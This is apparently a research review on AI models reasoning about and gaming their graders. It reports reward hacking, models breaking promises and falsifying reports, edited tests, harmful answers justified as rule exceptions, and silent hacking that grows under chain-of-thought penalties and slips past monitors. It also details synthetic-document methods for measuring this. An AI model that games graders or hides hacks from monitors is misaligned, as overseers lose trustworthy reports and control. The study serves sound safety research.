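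A separate experiment rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 steps of training, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of these requests, up from 8%, while the constitution-trained models did so for 60%. After 120 steps, their rate was about the same as the original model's. The constitution-trained models argued that their rules didn't apply before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model. One of their arguments was that a homemade knife was "just a small weapon".

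The reasons behind the rules made little difference in either experiment. Khursheed and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Li, Wichers and others, who found that explaining the values behind rules made a model less likely to reinterpret them. Those researchers didn't reward the model for breaking the rules afterwards. Good reasons may therefore help most when the grader doesn't reward breaking the rules.

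The experiment was limited because it used one fairly small model, ran training only once per constitution, and made every coding environment exploitable, which is much worse than a developer would normally allow. But it also found a problem for anyone relying on monitoring, since AI monitors caught fewer of the constitution-trained models' hacks than of the original's on the impossible software tasks, apparently because those models cheated on tasks where cheating was harder to spot.

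How a developer teaches the rules also matters. Khursheed and colleagues used a judge's score for part of the teaching, and many developers do something similar. The judge is itself a grader, so a model can learn to write about honesty in ways that score well without becoming more honest. Schoen and Nitishinskaya raise the same concern about o3's safety training.

### Penalising the words

The most tempting remedy, lowering the score whenever the chain of thought mentions the grader or a shortcut, still rewards the shortcut and also rewards the model for not mentioning it. Suppose an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average, a shortcut earns 1, and the developer subtracts 0.5 if the model mentions the shortcut. Taking the shortcut openly now earns 0.5, less than an honest attempt. But taking it silently still earns 1, and a larger penalty wouldn't change that.

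Google found evidence of this effect in an existing small training run, not part of any production model, that had put pressure on a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. During training, language associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

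If the 26% rise means 26% more hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 silent. Someone who read only the chains of thought would have seen an improvement while silent hacking roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the grader, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the drop in mentions, although the evidence is a single pair of runs.

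Grading the chain of thought doesn't always do visible damage. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded it in some of the training for recent models, and presented evidence that the models had not become harder to monitor. Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Gemini models may also be better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write. Cheng notes that they generally do better on a test of this ability, which could make it easier for them to satisfy a penalty on words without changing what they do.

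The same danger applies to metagaming. If a developer penalised every mention of graders, hidden tests and "watchers", the model would probably mention them less in its chains of thought. As in o3's log test, the developer would still need to find out whether the model had stopped modelling its evaluator or had only stopped writing about it, and the penalty would have damaged the most direct evidence of which had happened.

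## Testing whether a model has stopped modelling its evaluator

A developer can determine by analysis whether a scoring scheme rewards knowledge of the grader, but needs experiments to find out whether a model has stopped using that knowledge, because a model that ignores its grader can produce the same text as one that silently reasons about it. Researchers have examined what models write, what their internal activity represents, and whether their behaviour changes when their beliefs about the grader change. The evidence gets stronger in that order, but all three kinds can mislead.

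### Counting mentions of the grader

The easiest test is to have a second model read the chains of thought and flag any that discuss a grader. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 gives clear examples from early in training. In one, the model was adding a post to a business's social-media scheduler, and nothing in the task mentioned grading. Its chain of thought still included speculation about whether "the grader" would look for a signature in the stored post, and a list of four things the grader would probably check.

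Overall rates are harder to interpret than single examples. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, reports how often the model wrote about grading during reinforcement learning when the prompt hadn't mentioned it. Early in training, it did so in most long agentic coding episodes. In environments that train alignment and general helpfulness, the rate was about 5% at the end of training.

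Episode lengths changed during training, so Anthropic separated long episodes from short ones, and agentic coding from other tasks. Within each group, the rate stayed roughly constant. An overall average could have hidden this. Suppose a model mentions graders in 60% of long episodes and 20% of short ones. If the share of long episodes rises from a half to three-quarters, the overall rate rises from 40% to 50%, even though the rate for each length is unchanged. Similarly, a developer who shortened the tasks while changing the scoring could see the rate fall only because the tasks were shorter.

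A simple count also gives a passing remark the same weight as a plan. One flagged transcript that Anthropic picked at random came from a maths problem and mentioned a grader only twice. Anthropic doesn't think the model was gaming its grader in most of the flagged cases.

The larger problem for a developer who hopes the model has stopped is that a transcript with no mention of the grader is only weak evidence that it has. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested two checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 on tasks meant to bring out reward-seeking. The checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model took such actions without writing about the grader.

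Mentions can also become rarer while the behaviour continues, as happened in the small Google training run described earlier, which put pressure on a model's written reasoning. Some models may be able to leave them out without that pressure. Mythos 5.1 controls the content of its reasoning more reliably than almost any earlier Claude model, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that its chain of thought may become harder to monitor. Anthropic found no clear cases in the finished Opus 4.8 of the overt speculation it had seen early in training, but the model may still have been speculating without writing it down.

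### Reading the model's activations

As a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called *activations*, which can contain information that never appears in its output. Anthropic reads them with a *natural language autoencoder*, a tool that turns the activations at one point in a text into a short English description.

For Opus 4.8, Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of training episodes and applied the tool at 50 random points in each. A classifier then judged whether each description the tool produced was about a grader. In about 5% of episodes, the tool found signs of grader awareness even though the prompt hadn't mentioned grading and the model never wrote about it. In 0.5%, the model seemed to be adapting its behaviour to game the grader, but this figure includes episodes whose prompts mentioned grading.

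Anthropic doesn't treat these rates as precise, and they could be too low or too high. If a model thinks about its grader at 1% of the points in an episode, 50 random samples will miss it about 60% of the time. If the tool and classifier wrongly reported a grader at one point in a thousand, and these errors were independent, they would flag about 5% of episodes for a model that never thought about graders. Anthropic says other early experiments give it some confidence that the awareness isn't just an artifact of the tool. The measured 5% is also an average over training, so it doesn't show what the finished model does.

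For the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, Anthropic's researchers divided coding environments by how easily a model could exploit their graders. They found much more grader awareness in the high-risk group, and it increased during training. Most of it was passive recognition that a grader existed. Signs that the model was trying to exploit the grader appeared almost only in the high-risk environments. A monitor that read only the chains of thought flagged far fewer episodes.

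The researchers then tested whether this awareness affected behaviour. They recorded the model's activations for a short prompt about an assistant writing code, and for the same prompt with added words about training and grading. The difference gave them a direction that represents being graded. They could weaken that representation by pushing the activations in the opposite direction as the model worked, a technique called *steering*.

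Steering made the model less likely to tell users that minor decisions were judgement calls, draw their attention to its own good conduct or declare that it was following instructions. The part of its reward that depended on behaviour also fell, most of all when the steering direction specifically represented exploiting a grader. The content of the model's solutions changed little. The representation of a grader therefore seems to have helped the model earn reward mainly through the way it presented its work.

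These results come from a different version of the model than the one released, and Anthropic warns that the released version could behave differently. Steering can also change behaviour for reasons unrelated to the idea being removed. Opus 4.8 misbehaved more when Anthropic steered it against recognising tests. Steering it with directions taken from irrelevant pairs of sentences, about a train arriving or leaving, also increased misbehaviour, though by less. A developer needs such controls to distinguish the effect of removing one idea from the effect of disturbing the model.

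A low reading may also be due more to the setting than to the model. Anthropic found little grader awareness when its own staff used the model for coding, although it was common in some training environments. A developer who looked only at ordinary use might conclude that the habit had gone. Different measures can also disagree. Anthropic measured recognition of tests using activation readings, the autoencoder's descriptions and the model's answers when asked afterwards, and the results were only weakly correlated.

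Activations can show that a model represents a grader without showing that this representation affects its behavior. In one test of an early version of Mythos 5.1, the model spent many simulated months talking with a user who had become dependent on it. It behaved well, declining to make major decisions for the user and encouraging them to seek other support. The autoencoder's descriptions of its activations included "a reward-model scoring example", though nobody had mentioned grading. The model might have behaved just as well without representing a grader. To find out, a researcher would have to change what the model believed about the grader.

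### Changing what the model believes

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measures reward-seeking by changing a model's beliefs about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changes to match. The simplest way to change such a belief is to put a statement in the prompt. The paper describes a case in which a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number. A stray block of text indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

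Tests like this work only if the model takes the statement at face value. In one transcript, a model recognised the conflict between user and grader as a test and decided to side with the user because it expected graders to reward that. Its answer looked like loyalty to the user but came from reasoning about the evaluator. GPT-5.5 also treated such a conflict as a test and wrote its code the way users preferred. Højmark and colleagues chose these transcripts as illustrations, so the transcripts don't show how often this happens.

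To avoid the problem, the researchers changed the model's beliefs with *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which trains the model on invented articles, memos and transcripts that present a false claim as fact. For tests of coding style, the procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a feature of code with two interchangeable options, such as single or double quotation marks.
2. Generate about 4,600 documents in which OpenAI's grader rewards one option, and about as many in which another authority, such as users, prefers the other.
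3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on all these documents, and a second copy on a matching set with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same tasks, without mentioning the preferences, and compare how often each uses the first option.

The documents describe what people and graders want. They always leave out how AI models respond, because a model might imitate the behaviour it read about.

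The second authority is there to rule out an innocent explanation for following the grader. If a model learns only that the grader rewards double quotes and starts using them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like double quotes too. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem in early trials. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law favoured a certain style. The model reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style. If the documents say that the grader and users disagree, a model trying to serve users has no reason to follow the grader.

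### The log-odds gap

Let *R*₁ be the share of answers with a feature when the model believes the grader prefers it, and *R*₂ the share when the model believes the grader prefers the alternative. The measure is

Δ = ln[*R*₁/(1 − *R*₁)] − ln[*R*₂/(1 − *R*₂)].

A positive gap means behaviour follows the grader more than the other authority. The formula compares odds because percentages have little room to move near 0% or 100%. A rise from 90% to 99% gives a gap of 2.4, while a rise from 50% to 59% gives only 0.4. The odds are undefined at exactly 0% or 100%, so the researchers add one imaginary answer of each kind before calculating the share.

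They applied the same method to honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, then finds it needs the tool to finish its task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise and the gap calculated from those rates.

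| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Late in training, the odds of breaking the promise were 87 to 13 under one belief and 9 to 91 under the other. The first odds are about 68 times the second, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 4.2. For the early checkpoint, the ratio is only about 2.1. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to avoid a penalty, showed the same pattern.

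Reading that the grader rewards finishing barely changed how often the late checkpoint broke its promise, but reading that the grader rewards honesty made it mostly keep its promise, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. With the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made broken promises less common, perhaps because both drew attention to honesty. Comparing either copy with the original model would have mixed that effect with the effect of the belief about the grader. Comparing the two copies with each other mostly avoids this.

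### Checking the method on known models

To test whether the gap measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues built three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. One aimed to please users, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they instructed the model to act for that authority, kept the attempts in which it did so, rewrote the reasoning to remove any trace of the instruction, and trained the model on the result.

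On short Python problems, every version's gaps favoured the authority it had learned to please. The grader-pleasing version, for example, was 81 percentage points more likely to use a certain coding style when the grader preferred it and users didn't than when the preferences were reversed. On the other three sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model already favoured the grader, and this version had learned its role least well. Its gaps had still moved towards users, so the method detected the change even where it wrongly ranked the grader above users.

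For a more independent check, Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when it trained them on coding tasks. The table shows how far each model followed the grader when choosing between two ways of building a list in Python. The results are averaged over comparisons of the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and European law.

| Model | Before training that rewarded hacking | After |
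|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned the cheating methods these models had learned, so the larger gaps suggest a broader tendency to follow the grader. Redwood's impression from the training, independent of this measurement, was also that it had affected the first model more strongly than the second.

### What the method found in o3

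Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints from the part of o3's training where Schoen and Nitishinskaya had found that metagaming increased. For each checkpoint, they fine-tuned 36 copies to cover three features of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. They included European law as a comparison because a model has little reason to think about it while coding.

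Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever authority the grader opposed. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less, so the model wasn't simply becoming more responsive to everyone's preferences. The growth was clear on short Python problems and on the task with the broken promise, but smaller and less consistent on longer programming exercises and on coding tasks that included a moral dilemma.

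The researchers checked other explanations, such as later checkpoints absorbing documents better or reasoning for longer, and found none that accounted for the trend. But the trend comes from a single training run of one family of models. The checkpoints also had no safety training, so the results don't show how the o3 that OpenAI released would behave.

### Why a gap of zero is hard to interpret

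Developers hope to find a small gap, which would suggest that the model has stopped modelling its evaluator. That conclusion is the hardest to establish with this method, because a small gap can have several other causes.

- The model may not have absorbed the documents, or may not recall them during the task. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training repeatedly before the method worked. Even then, models that could state the new belief when asked often didn't bring it to mind in more complex tasks.
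- The model may give the grader and the other authority equal weight. The gap measures the influence of one against the other, so a model that cares a great deal about both can score zero.
- A more capable model may notice that someone has altered its beliefs, and hide how it would otherwise behave. The researchers found no clear case of this in their transcripts, but they doubt the method will always work on future models.
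- The model may think about the grader at length and then do what it would have done anyway. The gap measures influence on behaviour, so it misses reasoning that changes nothing.

The last case matters to developers who want to spare a model the effort of strategic reasoning as well as prevent its effects. They still have to look at the chain of thought and the activations.

A large gap can also be misleading, because the fine-tuning may change the model in unintended ways, or one authority's documents may be more convincing than another's. Differences in how convincing the documents are can bias a single measurement, but they are less of a concern when two versions of a model are fine-tuned on the same documents. The method is therefore better suited to comparing versions of a model than to judging one on its own.

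### An experiment that would answer the question

A mechanism designer needs to compare models that differ only in whether their training rewarded knowledge of the grader. Højmark and colleagues compared earlier models with later ones, and ordinary models with reward hackers. Damani and colleagues trained matched models under different confidence scores, but they measured accuracy and calibration, and under either reward the models had little to gain from working out who was grading them.

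An experiment could start with one checkpoint that already shows a clear gap in favour of the grader. Researchers would train copies of it to answer factual questions and state their confidence in each answer. Each question would come from one of two graders, and its wording would hint at which one.

- In the truthful condition, both graders use strictly proper scores, so an honest confidence is best whichever grader is scoring.
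- In the strategic condition, one grader penalises squared error and the other absolute error. As in the earlier forecasting example, a model that is 70% sure of its answer gains 0.04 points on average by learning which grader it faces.
- In the baseline condition, the checkpoint gets no further training.

Without the baseline, the researchers couldn't tell whether truthful scoring had weakened the habit or strategic scoring had strengthened it. To confirm that the incentives are what they intended, they would also need to tell some copies of the model which grader they face. This should raise the average reward in the strategic condition and leave it unchanged in the truthful one. If the reward rises in both, the model is using the information for something else, such as deciding how hard to work.

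After training, researchers could run two tests on the trained task. The first is to swap the clue and see whether the model's stated confidence changes. The second is to measure the gap using documents that say the grader now rewards high confidence while users prefer caution, and documents that say the reverse. The two tests can give different results, because a model that ignores the clue may have learned only that both graders reward honesty, and may stop being honest once it believes the grader rewards something else.

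The researchers could measure the gap outside the trained task, on coding style and on the test with the broken promise. The table shows how to interpret the main possible results for the truthful condition, relative to the baseline.

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The gap shrinks on the trained task and elsewhere | Truthful scoring weakened the general habit of following the grader |
| The gap shrinks only on the trained task | The model learned to disregard the grader in one kind of task |
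| The clue stops mattering, but the gap stays the same | The model is honest because it believes honesty pays |
| Neither changes | Removing the gain left the existing habit in place |

The last result is quite likely if nothing in training discourages the model from thinking about the grader. The researchers could repeat all the training with a small penalty on the length of the reasoning, and see whether this thinking declines faster under truthful scoring than under strategic scoring.

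They would also need to show that their method could have found a gap if there was one. They could train a copy of the truthfully trained model to please graders, then check that the same documents reveal the change. They could also ask each copy about the new beliefs, both directly and during the tasks. Including European law among the authorities would help expose a model that cares equally about graders and users, because such a model should favour both over the law.

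Chance could easily hide a modest effect. With 300 answers per copy and rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between two gaps is about 0.45, so a fall from 0.7 to 0.4 could be noise. Training runs also vary, so each trained condition needs several. Three runs of each of the two trained conditions, plus the baseline, would make seven models to test. Each model would need 12 fine-tuned copies to cover three features, two opposing authorities and two sets of documents for each pairing. That makes 84 copies before any tests of honesty, fewer than the 144 that Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned to test coding style in o3.
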